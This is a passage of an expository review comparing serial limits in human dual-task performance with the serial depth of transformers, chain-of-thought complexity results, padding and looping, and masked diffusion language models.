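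The queue seems to include more than picking keys. Pashler concludes that it covers choosing actions and probably memory retrieval in general. *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding*, published in 2026, finds that choosing a key in response to something seen also interferes with memorising spoken material. This matters for reasoning, which relies on memory at almost every step.

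### Following two tasks through the brain

Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, looked for the queue in the brain. They argue that earlier studies lacked either the speed or the spatial detail to follow two overlapping tasks separately. They scanned the whole brain every 199 milliseconds, about ten times as fast as usual. In one task, 26 people heard one of eight sounds and moved their eyes to the matching position on a screen. In the other, they saw one of eight colours and pressed the matching button.

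Each task took about 1,066 milliseconds when done alone. The second response took 1,072 milliseconds when the signals were 1,500 milliseconds apart, but 1,607 milliseconds when they were 300 milliseconds apart. The first response slowed by only 32 milliseconds.

The group trained a program to recognise, from the activity in a brain region, which of the eight sounds or colours a person was dealing with. In the auditory cortex, activity specific to the sound kept its normal timing when the sound came second. In a network of frontal and parietal regions that takes part in many demanding tasks, the first task's activity had its usual timing, but the second task's activity peaked 697 milliseconds later than when people did that task alone. In people with longer response delays, the second task's activity also tended to start later (a correlation of 0.44), but the timing of its peak was not reliably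 linked to the response delay.

This is good evidence that the second task waits partway through its processing in the brain. The evidence for parallel perception is narrower. It comes only from hearing, because eye movements disturbed the signal from the visual cortex too much for the same analysis. The scans also show motor regions taking part in the choice, so choosing and responding are less clearly separated than in the three-stage model.

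The response times give a rough estimate of the maximum speedup for these harder tasks. If people make strictly one choice at a time and the two tasks have equally long stages, the choice stage lasts about 835 milliseconds, which is the delay of 535 plus the gap of 300. The whole task takes 1,066 milliseconds, and dividing that by 835 gives 1.3, so a person doing any number of such tasks together would be at most 1.3 times as fast as someone doing them in turn. The limit is this low because choosing among eight options takes up most of each task.

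### Sharing instead of queueing

Navon and Miller, and later Tombu and Jolicoeur, developed a rival account in which people can make both choices at once, but more slowly, because the two share a limited capacity. *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* describes the bottleneck as a special case of this account, in which the first task gets all the capacity until its choice is complete.

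The two accounts are hard to tell apart. In the earlier example with a gap of 50 milliseconds, suppose the person divides capacity equally whenever both choices are under way. The first choice has full capacity from 100 to 150 milliseconds and half after that, so it ends at 350 instead of 250. By then the second choice has completed 100 of its 150 milliseconds of work, and with full capacity it ends at 400. The second response therefore takes 450 milliseconds, the same as with a strict queue. Only the first response differs, taking 450 milliseconds instead of 350.

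The small loss on the first task in the scanner therefore fits a nearly strict queue. But Pashler acknowledges that the first response slows down in some experiments, and people may well share capacity between the tasks more when nobody tells them which comes first. Both tasks are finished 500 milliseconds after the first signal whether people queue them or share a fixed capacity between them, so sharing doesn't change the ceiling of 2.3.

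### Two thousand trials of practice

Meyer and Kieras raised a more serious challenge by proposing that practised people can choose two responses at once at full speed. They thought the usual delay occurs because people choose to hold back one task, either out of caution or because the instructions give the other task priority.

Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues tested this in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001) with eight students, one of whom they later excluded for making too many errors. The students said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show where a circle appeared. The tone and the circle came at the same moment. The students earned bonuses for speed and were told to treat the tasks as equally important. In the first session that combined the tasks, the spoken response took 121 milliseconds longer than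 when the students did that task alone, and the key press took 46 milliseconds longer. After five sessions and about 2,000 trials of each task, the delays had fallen to 11 and 4 milliseconds, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Defenders of the bottleneck can reply that the two choices no longer overlapped in time. A practised student pressed the key after 279 milliseconds but took 445 to speak. If the press itself took 100 milliseconds, the student had chosen the key by about 180, perhaps before starting to choose a word. Pressing the key that matches a position may also require hardly any choosing.

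Schumacher and colleagues answered with two more experiments. In one, the same students had to respond to the tone first, with the circle appearing 50 to 1,000 milliseconds after it. The delay came back, and errors on the key task rose from 2.6% at the longest gap to 12% at the shortest. The group took this as evidence that the priority instructions produce the delay. But the experiment doesn't settle the question, because a real bottleneck would have much the same effect when the instructions put the tone first.

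The third experiment is more informative. Eleven new students learned scrambled pairings of positions and fingers, which made the key task as slow as the spoken one, so the choices in the two tasks could no longer easily avoid overlapping in time. After six sessions, doing both tasks at once still slowed the spoken response by an average of 96 milliseconds and the key press by 56. The delay was almost zero for some students and considerable for others, a difference Schumacher and colleagues attribute to daring and cautious scheduling.

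The students who showed no delay are evidence against a long, unavoidable wait between choices, but they don't rule out a very short one. Practice speeds up the tasks, and if it cuts the choice in the earlier example from 150 milliseconds to 30, one choice can delay the other by at most 30 milliseconds. The ceiling then rises from 2.3 to 230/30, or about 7.7, even though choices are still made one at a time.

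Cautious scheduling doesn't seem to explain every delay either. Yue and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept queueing tasks even though working in parallel would have been more efficient and the experimenters paid them to do so. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts*, published in 2025, still presents the structural and strategic accounts as rivals.

Researchers haven't settled the matter with computer models either. Byrne and Anderson (2001) built one in which perception, thought and movement run in parallel, but each handles essentially one thing at a time. It reproduces the refractory period, including subtle results that Meyer and Kieras had explained by assuming parallel thought.

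This dispute probably matters less for research and planning than it seems to. The students became fast by repeating three or four fixed pairings thousands of times, but someone working on a new proof or an unfamiliar plan rarely faces the same choice twice.

### A hundred steps in half a second

We can infer little from the queue between tasks about how the brain carries out any one of them. In 1982 the computer scientists Feldman and Ballard estimated a limit on the number of steps in a single task. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can recognise a picture in a few hundred milliseconds. At five milliseconds a step, only a hundred successive steps fit into half a second. Computer programs of the time needed millions of steps for comparable jobs, so Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do a great deal at each step.

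In computing terms, quick acts of this kind have an enormous amount of work and a very short span. The same is true of the choice that has to queue. If it takes 150 milliseconds, it has time for about thirty steps in a row, each of which can involve a great many neurons. So a person who can make only one choice at a time may still make each one in a highly parallel way.

The argument is strong for quick acts, which leave time for few steps, but much weaker for slow ones. An hour has room for 720,000 steps of five milliseconds, and we can't tell from the argument how many of those steps an hour of reasoning needs, or how many must happen in sequence.

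### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate how much information people process per second, whatever the task. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely.

A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. A record holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at nearly 12 bits per second. The champion at memorising a shuffled pack of cards reached 18 bits per second. Most of the other estimates lie between 5 and 50 bits per second, with reading and object recognition near the top. By comparison, the light-sensitive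 cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

These figures are less precise than the name "ten bits" suggests, but a factor of five hardly matters next to a factor of a hundred million. A low rate doesn't by itself show that thinking is serial. If a chess player could examine a million positions at once before playing a single move, the move would still carry only a few bits, because the measure counts the decision and not the work behind it.

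Zheng and Meister therefore need separate evidence that people follow one line of thought at a time, and they cite the refractory period. They add that people at a party follow one conversation and lose track of the others, and that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. The chess example is the closest to deliberate planning. The lines of play that follow from different moves don't depend on each other, so a player who could examine them at the same time would have a large advantage.

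A shortage of neurons doesn't explain this. Zheng and Meister point to a realistic simulation of simple decision-making that uses 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. They suggest that we think about one thing at a time because thought evolved from the control of movement. An early animal following a smell could be in only one place and had to pick one direction, so its brain needed to handle only one such problem at a time. This plausibly explains why handling one problem at a time was once enough, but not what prevents a modern brain from handling several at once.

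The main objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals with which the body stands, walks and recovers from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei said in The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. Zheng and Meister had considered unconscious learning and thought it adds little. When kittens grow up surrounded by vertical stripes, for example, their visual system adapts to a narrower range of angles, which amounts to about two bits. But that example is about learning from images and doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about controlling the body.

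*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses the estimate in relation to brain implants and stresses that the rate covers only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so hitting the same key harder adds nothing to it. The article also suggests that better connections may not help people make their next decision correspondingly faster. If so, an implant that read a researcher's conclusions instantly would save the time spent typing them, but much less of the time spent reaching them.

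### From half-second choices to long reasoning

Dual-task experiments with tones and keys measure a limit of the person. The two choices don't depend on each other, so a second person could make one of them without waiting. A second person wouldn't help in this way with a proof whose lines depend on one another. The tasks in these experiments are deliberately independent, so the results can't be used to estimate how much of a long argument has to be done in order.

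They do suggest that one person gains little by pursuing two demanding lines of thought together. If choosing and remembering both go through the same queue, someone comparing two strategies for a proof has to alternate between them. The possible gain depends on the share of the work time spent in that queue. If the share is 90%, as might be true of mental arithmetic, the speedup is at most about 1.1 times. More overlap is possible when the work is mostly waiting. A biologist can keep many slow experiments going by staggering them, just as one supervisor could serve ten researchers who staggered their appointments.

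Even the claim about alternating goes well beyond the data. The experiments time responses that take about a second or less, mostly to signals that require an immediate answer. They don't show whether someone makes progress on a hard problem while washing the dishes, or how much they forget of one argument while working on another for an hour. To find out, researchers would have to give people long problems and compare their results when they work on several at once with their results when they work on one at a time.

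## A single chain of thought: why some problems need many steps

Feldman and Ballard had to estimate how many successive steps fit into one quick act of the brain. For a language model, we know the number because engineers choose it. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use the same number of layers to produce each token, however long the text so far is. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers provide, the model has to write down intermediate results, called its chain of thought, and build on them before it answers.

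### Wide layers and short paths

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers. In every layer, each position gathers information from the lists at earlier positions, a process called attention, and then updates its own list with a small fixed calculation. The network can update all positions at the same time because each update uses only the previous layer's lists. A longer text therefore adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers. Training is also fast because the network can process every position of a known text at once.

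The span grows slightly as the text gets longer, because attention adds up numbers from all earlier positions, and adding T numbers in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives an upper limit on the longest chain of basic operations behind a single token. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T. Lengthening the text from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 raises this limit from 11,522 operations to 11,662, or about 1%.

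Within the network, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, but never from higher layers to lower ones. The lower layers therefore can't use a result computed in the top layer, even at later positions. Writing a token gets around this, because the token enters the bottom layer at the next position and passes through every layer again. In a model with 60 layers, reading a 10,000-token question takes 60 layer computations in sequence, while writing 10,000 tokens can take 600,000. Extra chips can share the arithmetic within a layer, but the model still can't start each new token until it has finished the one before.

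### AC0 and TC0

Theorists study the limits of a fixed stack by comparing it with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, so depth corresponds to span, and the number of gates corresponds to work.

The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a depth that stays the same for every input length. Each gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. An AC0 circuit can check whether any of a million switches is on. But mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits can't compute, for every number of switches, whether an odd number are on or whether more than half are on.

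TC0 adds a gate that outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With this gate, circuits of fixed depth can count, add up a long list of numbers, multiply and divide. Both classes lie inside NC, where the depth may grow as a power of the logarithm of the input length.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what a transformer can solve if it answers immediately. It can solve only AC0 problems if it stores every number with a fixed number of digits, and only TC0 problems if the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to number the positions. The proof replaces the arithmetic in each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. In the TC0 case, the circuits need majority gates to average over the whole text.

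Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems one processor can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Most claims about what a transformer can't do without a chain of thought therefore depend on the assumption that TC0 is smaller.

### How much a written chain adds

Suppose the number of tokens a model may write grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so that it may write about twenty for an input of a million tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a short chain doesn't let the model solve problems outside AC0 or TC0, because a wide circuit can try every possible chain. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, there are only about a million chains of twenty. The circuit tries them all at once and checks that each token is the one the model would have written after those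 before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit takes the answer from it. The laboratory that ran all forty candidate experiments used the same method.

Twenty written tokens can still be useful in practice. A model that chooses from 100,000 different tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰ different chains of twenty. That number counts as a fixed power of the input length, so the theorem holds, but the circuit would be too large to build.

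Longer chains let transformers solve more problems, even in theory. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) have each written token record one step of a simple computer. A transformer that writes about as many tokens as its input contains can do every finite-state task, meaning any task that only requires remembering which of a fixed number of situations currently holds. If the number of written tokens can be any fixed power of the input length, transformers of this kind solve exactly the problems in P, including the P-complete ones.

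| Written tokens for an input of length n | What the model can solve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most AC0 problems | Fixed number of digits |
| None | At most TC0 problems | Digits grow with log n |
| In proportion to log n | The same upper limits as with none | As above |
| In proportion to n | At least all finite-state tasks | Digits grow with log n, idealised attention |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Digits grow with log n, idealised attention |

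Idealised attention gives equal weight to all the best-matching positions and none to the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal also slightly change how each layer rescales its input. Li and colleagues keep the number of digits fixed and show that a model writing T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates, but they allow a different model for each input length.

In the proof, each token is the output of one gate in a circuit. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the text, and the numbers that mark each position specify which gate comes next. Someone must therefore already have worked out the circuit and stored it in the model. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this circuit, and a researcher facing a new problem doesn't have one to follow.

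Writing one token per gate also makes the chain as long as the circuit's work, even if the circuit's span is much shorter. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe an arithmetic expression that takes eleven steps one at a time, but only three rounds if independent parts are computed in parallel. They call this the sequentiality bottleneck of chain of thought.

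### Five cups and a thousand shuffles

Five cups sit in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them. The task is to find where every cup ends up. Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates can be turned into a problem of this kind. Unless TC0 contains all those problems, which theorists doubt, no fixed stack of layers can track the cups through lists of every length.

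A chain of thought makes the task easy. The model writes down the arrangement after the first instruction, applies the second instruction to that arrangement, and continues through the list. A list of 1,024 instructions takes 1,024 sequential steps.

But the problem doesn't require working through the shuffles one at a time. Any two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, and we can work out which one without knowing where the cups are. For example, swapping the first two cups and then the second and third moves the first cup to third place and the other two one place to the left. So with 1,024 shuffles, 512 workers can each combine two neighbouring ones, 256 can combine the results, and so on, until a single shuffle is left after ten rounds.

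This balanced tree takes 1,023 combinations, so the work is about the same as before, but the span is 10 instead of 1,024. The average parallelism is 102. Even 32 workers would finish in 36 rounds, 28 times as fast as one worker. Someone who saw only the written chain might have thought that the task couldn't be divided. But an ordinary language model wouldn't save time by writing out the tree, because it would still write the 1,023 combinations one after another.

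The tree works because combining two shuffles of five cups always gives one of the same 120 shuffles, so the description never gets longer. If each instruction changed a thousand switches in complicated ways, the combined effect of several instructions might have no short description, and a worker would have to prepare for an enormous number of starting positions. To tell whether a task can be divided, we therefore need to know how compactly workers can summarise several steps before they know the starting point, as well as whether each step depends on the last.

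### What trained models learn

A transformer can build the tree out of layers instead of written tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that for a list of n shuffles, or any other finite-state task, it is enough to have

4 log₂ n + 5

layers, with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. By this formula, 29 layers can handle 64 shuffles, 45 can handle 1,024, and 77 can handle 262,144. A fixed stack does have a limit on such tasks, but every four extra layers double the length it can handle.

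They tested this by training transformers from scratch on 100 million lists of shuffles of five objects. For each network they recorded the longest list on which it was still at least 95% accurate, keeping the best of several training runs. The fitted curve rises from about 23 shuffles with 6 layers to about 310 with 24, which means 4.8 extra layers for each doubling. Widening the network helped much less. At 6 layers, making it eight times wider raised the limit only from about 9 shuffles to 30. The close match with the theory suggests that the networks learned something like the tree, but the experiment measured only their accuracy, not how they reached the answer.

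Li and colleagues tested the written chain on the same kind of task. Small transformers mostly stayed at around 20% accuracy without a chain, no better than guessing among five numbers, but even shallow ones learned the task with it. The partial results in the chain might have helped simply by giving the networks more to learn from, so the researchers also trained networks to predict the same partial results without being able to read them back. The networks that could use the chain still did better. They also did better on repeated squaring and on finding the output of a network of logic gates, two tasks that theorists believe nobody can divide efficiently.

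Adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by seven is a useful comparison, because the work is easy to split into parts that can be done in parallel. Shallow networks in the control group did well on lists of moderate length, though a chain of thought helped on longer ones. For all these tasks, the experimenters knew an exact method and used it to write the training chains. The results therefore show that networks can learn to follow a long method, but not that they would discover one.

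### Padding, looping and hidden thoughts

Engineers can also add width or depth without having the model write readable text. The simplest way to add width is to pad the input with blank tokens. The blanks give every layer more positions to calculate in, but they are known in advance, so they carry no result from the top layer back to the bottom. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), when the number of blank tokens can be any fixed power of the input length n, transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0.

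This explains the result of a 2022 experiment that Li and colleagues discuss. Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write one dot for each token it would have needed to solve the problem, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Later researchers got better results on various tasks by using blank tokens, which can happen when a task needs more width.

Looping adds depth by running the text through the same block of layers several times, with more passes for longer inputs. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) find that transformers with both looping and padding match circuits whose depth grows in the same way as the number of loops. If that number can be any fixed power of the logarithm of the input length, these transformers can solve every problem in NC. What they can compute depends on their depth and on the number of digits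 they calculate with. As long as there are enough digits to number the positions, the network's width and the choice between two common kinds of attention make no difference.

Padding and looping can be combined to determine whether a railway network has a route between two stations. Merrill and Sabharwal's method first marks every pair of stations with a direct connection. The next round marks every pair that can be linked through one station in between, and each later round doubles the length of the routes covered. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 stations, but the method needs a blank token for every combination of start, midpoint and destination, or about a billion tokens. An ordinary search examines each connection once, so its span and work are both at most about a million steps. Padding and looping reduce the span to ten rounds but increase the work about ten-thousandfold, because every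 token is processed in every round.

Looping can solve this problem in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the input, but a chain of thought of that length probably can't. Looping seems to lose nothing in exchange. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can do any deterministic calculation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

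A model can also keep a chain of thought without putting it into words. In 2024 Hao and colleagues proposed feeding the top layer's list of numbers back into the bottom layer without turning it into a token. This adds as much depth per step as writing does, and the list can hold much more than a single token, which holds only about 17 bits if there are 100,000 to choose from. But people can't read the list. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a model's opaque serial depth as the longest calculation it can do between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer this is limited to the layers that produce one token, but it grows with each thought the model feeds back as numbers.

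Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that opaque serial depth has grown only slowly in recent years among models with public internals. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including its flagship Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, current models still get most of their additional serial computation from writing more tokens, and people who want to check the models' reasoning can at least read those tokens.

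### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Even with looping and padding, some problems in P still seem out of reach unless the number of successive steps grows much faster than logarithmically. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems in machine learning are of this kind. For them, "increasing parallel computation alone is insufficient", and progress requires more serial computation. The paper calls a problem parallel if it lies in NC and inherently serial otherwise.

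By that definition, tracking the cups and finding the railway route are parallel problems, although a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve either one at every size without a chain of thought. So if a transformer fails at a problem without a chain of thought, that is weak evidence that the problem is inherently serial.

Rule 110 is a simple example of a computation that needs many steps. It starts with a row of cells, each on or off, and eight rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Researchers have proved that this system can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut to the thousandth row would also be a shortcut for other programs. Processors can update all the cells in a row at once, but they have to produce the rows in order.

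The mechanics of many moving bodies is a more practical example. Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982 that perfectly elastic billiard balls can imitate any computer by bouncing off walls and each other. Liu and colleagues conclude that a method that can predict the exact positions of the bodies in any such system must work step by step. This is consistent with the long runs of molecular dynamics simulations, but the argument relies on very carefully placed balls, and a protein in water might be easier to predict.

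Liu and colleagues' third example is a series of decisions in which each action affects the next situation. They construct cases in which even a nearly optimal choice requires inherently serial computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a related 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about finding the best plan when the problem lists every situation, action and probability. If the usual conjectures hold, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve this problem in general. The theorem assumes an exact and complete description of the world, which people making real plans rarely have.

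Liu and colleagues acknowledge two important limits. Their claims, like P-completeness, concern only the worst case. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and the work of finding it much easier to divide, as with ParSplice's molecular paths. They add that for problems outside P, the main difficulty is usually the amount of computation rather than the order in which it must be done.

The argument is weakest for mathematical questions. Liu and colleagues observe that a school problem can be drawn as a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and that evaluating such networks is P-complete in general, but this doesn't show that typical school problems are hard to divide. If each intermediate result is used only once, the network is a formula, and circuits of logarithmic depth can evaluate logical formulas of any length. Someone working out the cost of a shopping list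 can price the items in any order, or split the list with a friend. Finding a proof is a different task, and may be difficult because one must choose what to calculate.

### Do longer chains give better answers?

Liu and colleagues support their hypothesis with other researchers' experiments. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to control the length of its reasoning and tested it on four collections of competition mathematics. For the same total number of tokens, one longer chain consistently did better than a majority vote among shorter ones. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) also found that, on doctoral-level science questions, accuracy kept rising with longer chains until the model filled its context window, while accuracy from voting levelled off.

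These results show that length was useful, but they don't measure how much of the work had to be done in order. A chain of 9,000 tokens can contain three independent attempts at a problem, each 2,500 tokens long, and a 1,500-token comparison of the results. Three copies of the model could have made those attempts at the same time, and a fourth could then have compared them. The span is therefore 4,000 tokens, and the possible speedup is 2.25. Voting over short chains is also a poor substitute for dividing a problem, because no copy builds on what another has found.

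Not every written token adds a step to the reasoning. A token lengthens the chain of dependent steps only if later tokens use it, and much of a written argument is connecting words and restatements. The model may also have reached its answer before it writes the explanation. The dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment are the extreme case, since they add length without passing on any result.

Li and colleagues mention the more puzzling finding that prompts demonstrating step-by-step reasoning can improve a model's answers even when the reasoning in the examples is wrong. This suggests that the examples help partly by getting the model to write steps at all. The answers may still depend on the steps the model writes, since those may well be correct even though the examples weren't.

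Researchers can test whether a step matters by changing its written result and checking whether the later steps and the answer change too. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it by another route or calculated it within its layers. Even a step that the answer depends on could have been done at the same time as its neighbours, like the prices on the shopping list. Measuring a chain's span therefore requires finding out which earlier results each step used, which can't be done by counting tokens.

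## Language models that write many tokens at once

An ordinary language model needs one pass through its network for every token it writes. Masked diffusion models can write several tokens in one pass, which saves time but causes mistakes when those tokens depend on one another.

### From blanks to text

To train a masked diffusion model, engineers replace a random share of the tokens in text with blanks and have the network predict the missing tokens. Unlike an ordinary language model, the network can use the text on both sides of a blank.

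To write an answer, the program starts with the question followed by a row of blanks. The network estimates the probability of each possible token for every blank at once. The program fills in some blanks, runs the network again with the new tokens in place, and repeats until no blanks are left. If it fills 20 blanks per pass, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 passes instead of 1,000.

The program needs a rule for choosing which blanks to fill. It can pick them at random, or pick the few where the network is most confident. It can also fill every blank where the most likely token has a probability above some threshold, such as 90%, and if none qualifies, fill only the one where the network is most confident. Many programs divide a long answer into blocks and finish each block before starting the next.

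The shorter span requires more total work. An ordinary model stores its calculations for earlier tokens, so it processes each position once. Svete and Sabharwal point out that masked diffusion models can't store calculations this way, because every new token can affect the calculations at all positions. Fifty passes over 1,000 positions require 50,000 updates, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary model.

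### "New City"

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main weakness of this method with two city names. Suppose the next two tokens should be "New York" or "Mexico City", with equal probability. A perfect network gives "New" and "Mexico" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "City" 50% each for the second. If the program fills both blanks in the same step, it draws the tokens independently, so it writes "New City" a quarter of the time and "Mexico York" another quarter. If it fills in "New" first and runs the network again, the probability of "York" rises to 100%.

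Better training can't fix this, because the network's probabilities for each blank were already correct. The error comes from treating the two choices as independent. Kang and colleagues measure how dependent the tokens are by their total correlation:

C = H(y₁) + H(y₂) + … + H(yₙ) − H(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome once the question is known. In the example, each token alone takes one bit to record, but the pair also takes one bit because the first token determines the second. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

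Kang and colleagues prove that the total correlation among the tokens is a lower bound on the error of any model that writes them all in one step. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. When the model takes several steps, the bound is the sum of the total correlations within each step, given the tokens already written. The bound is zero if the model writes one token at a time. If the tokens are divided among the steps in the best way, the bound never rises as the number of steps increases.

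### Copying and shuffling

The bound can be calculated exactly for simple operations on a list. The table shows it in bits for a model that writes the entire new list in one step.

| Task | Formula for n items | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the item at a given position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace one item, chosen at random | (n − 1) log₂(n/(n − 1)) | 1.37 | 1.44 |
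| Shuffle the list at random | n log₂ n − log₂ n! | 11.4 | 139.6 |

Writing every token at once adds no error when a model copies a list, because the question determines every token. When the model replaces a random item, the error is at most 1.44 bits, however long the list is. When it shuffles the list, each item must appear exactly once, so every choice restricts all the others, and the bound on the error grows without limit as the list gets longer.

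It still grows without limit when the model writes only two items per step. If m items are left, two independent draws pick the same item with probability 1/m. For a list of ten, the chance of a valid shuffle is therefore 9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 25%. That chance falls to 8% for a hundred items and 2.5% for a thousand. Most of the risk comes near the end, when few items are left.

A confidence threshold helps with shuffling but can make random replacement fail. In a shuffle, no item has a probability above 50% until only one is left, so a threshold of 90% makes the program write one item at a time, and the result is always valid. But when the program must replace one random item in a list of twenty, each position has a 95% chance of staying the same. All twenty pass the threshold at once, and if the program always takes the most likely token, it copies the list unchanged.

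### Queues, sentences and puzzles

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark of 17 tasks to test whether these problems also occur in more realistic settings. Ten tasks involve rearranging a queue of customers, five involve writing short texts, and two are number puzzles. Most of the results they discuss come from LLaDA 1.5, an open masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters.

With queues of three to six customers, the model copied names almost perfectly no matter how many tokens it wrote per step. When it wrote one token at a time, it was almost perfect at replacing a random customer, but less than 50% accurate at replacing the customer in a given position. As it wrote more tokens per step, its accuracy fell rapidly on the random replacement and stayed about the same on the given position. This is good evidence for the theory, because parallel writing reduced accuracy more on the task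 that was easier for the model one token at a time. Accuracy fell most on shuffling, from nearly perfect to zero.

The texts had almost no grammatical errors when the model wrote one token at a time. Writing more tokens at once hurt paraphrases least, since the original text already determines much of the wording. It did the most harm when the model had to make up a sentence from unrelated words, where each choice affects many others.

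Extra training on the queue tasks raised accuracy at replacing a given customer to nearly 100%, even with parallel writing, but didn't prevent the decline on shuffling. Having the model write out intermediate steps first reduced the decline, but took eight times as many tokens. Kang and colleagues also calculated that the program would be considerably faster at the same accuracy if the best confidence threshold for each question were known in advance, so better rules for choosing the blanks could still help a lot. Their tests mostly used short outputs, and longer texts may behave differently.

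### Choices and calculations

Total correlation measures how much random choices depend on one another, but not how long it takes to work out an answer. A Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so the total correlation of its blanks is zero, and a perfect network could fill them all at once. But a network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to solve the puzzle in a single pass.

This gives a second reason to write tokens one after another. A model has to choose "New" before it can write "York", whereas it has to work out other digits before it can fill in a difficult Sudoku digit. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) describes an experiment by Wewer and colleagues in which a diffusion model that filled in all the digits at once solved easy Sudokus but failed on hard ones. The model did best when it filled in one digit at a time.

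Two groups of theorists have published results that seem to contradict each other on whether more denoising steps can make up for a model's fixed number of layers, as a written chain of thought does.

### A theorem against extra steps

A network with a fixed number of layers can usually solve only TC0 problems in one pass. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model whose network has this limit can't solve any other problems, even if it takes infinitely many steps.

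Their theorem concerns continuous diffusion, the kind used for images, in which an answer is a point in a continuous space rather than a row of tokens. Training adds random noise to correct answers, and the network learns the score, a direction that leads from a noisy point towards more likely answers. To produce an answer, the program starts from pure noise and moves a little in this direction at each step.

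The proof uses a bound on how fast this process converges, which Li and Yan published in 2024. After T steps, the error is at most

c · d (log T)³/T + c · ε √(log T)

Here c is a constant, d is roughly the number of independent directions in which correct answers can vary, and ε is the network's error in estimating the score. The formula doesn't include the length of the question, so if the network is accurate enough and d doesn't grow with the question, some fixed number of steps is enough for questions of every length. If c and d were both 1 and the network were perfect, 1,000 steps would bring the bound down to 0.33, whether the question had ten tokens or a million. A fixed number of passes through a network of fixed depth is a calculation of fixed depth. The proof then removes the randomness by taking a majority vote over several runs with suitable random numbers. It proves that such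 numbers exist but doesn't give a way to find them.

Liu and colleagues point out that real diffusion models also stop improving after a limited number of steps. Image quality levels off at about 300 steps, and one early language model produced text of about the same quality with 32 steps as with 1,024. But newer language models can benefit from more steps. In *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the perplexity of text from a small masked diffusion model fell from 117 with 64 steps to 43 with 1,024. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. This improvement is consistent with the theorem, because with more steps the program fills fewer blanks at a time and makes fewer mistakes like "New City", even if the additional steps don't help it with difficult calculations.

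The theorem also assumes that the network has learned the score well. Liu shows that without this requirement, continuous diffusion can carry out any computation. He describes a pinball machine in which the position of the ball stores the contents of a computer's memory, and the network steers the ball from one instruction to the next. The ball doesn't settle on an answer after a fixed number of steps, so the bound doesn't apply.

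### A theorem in favour of extra steps

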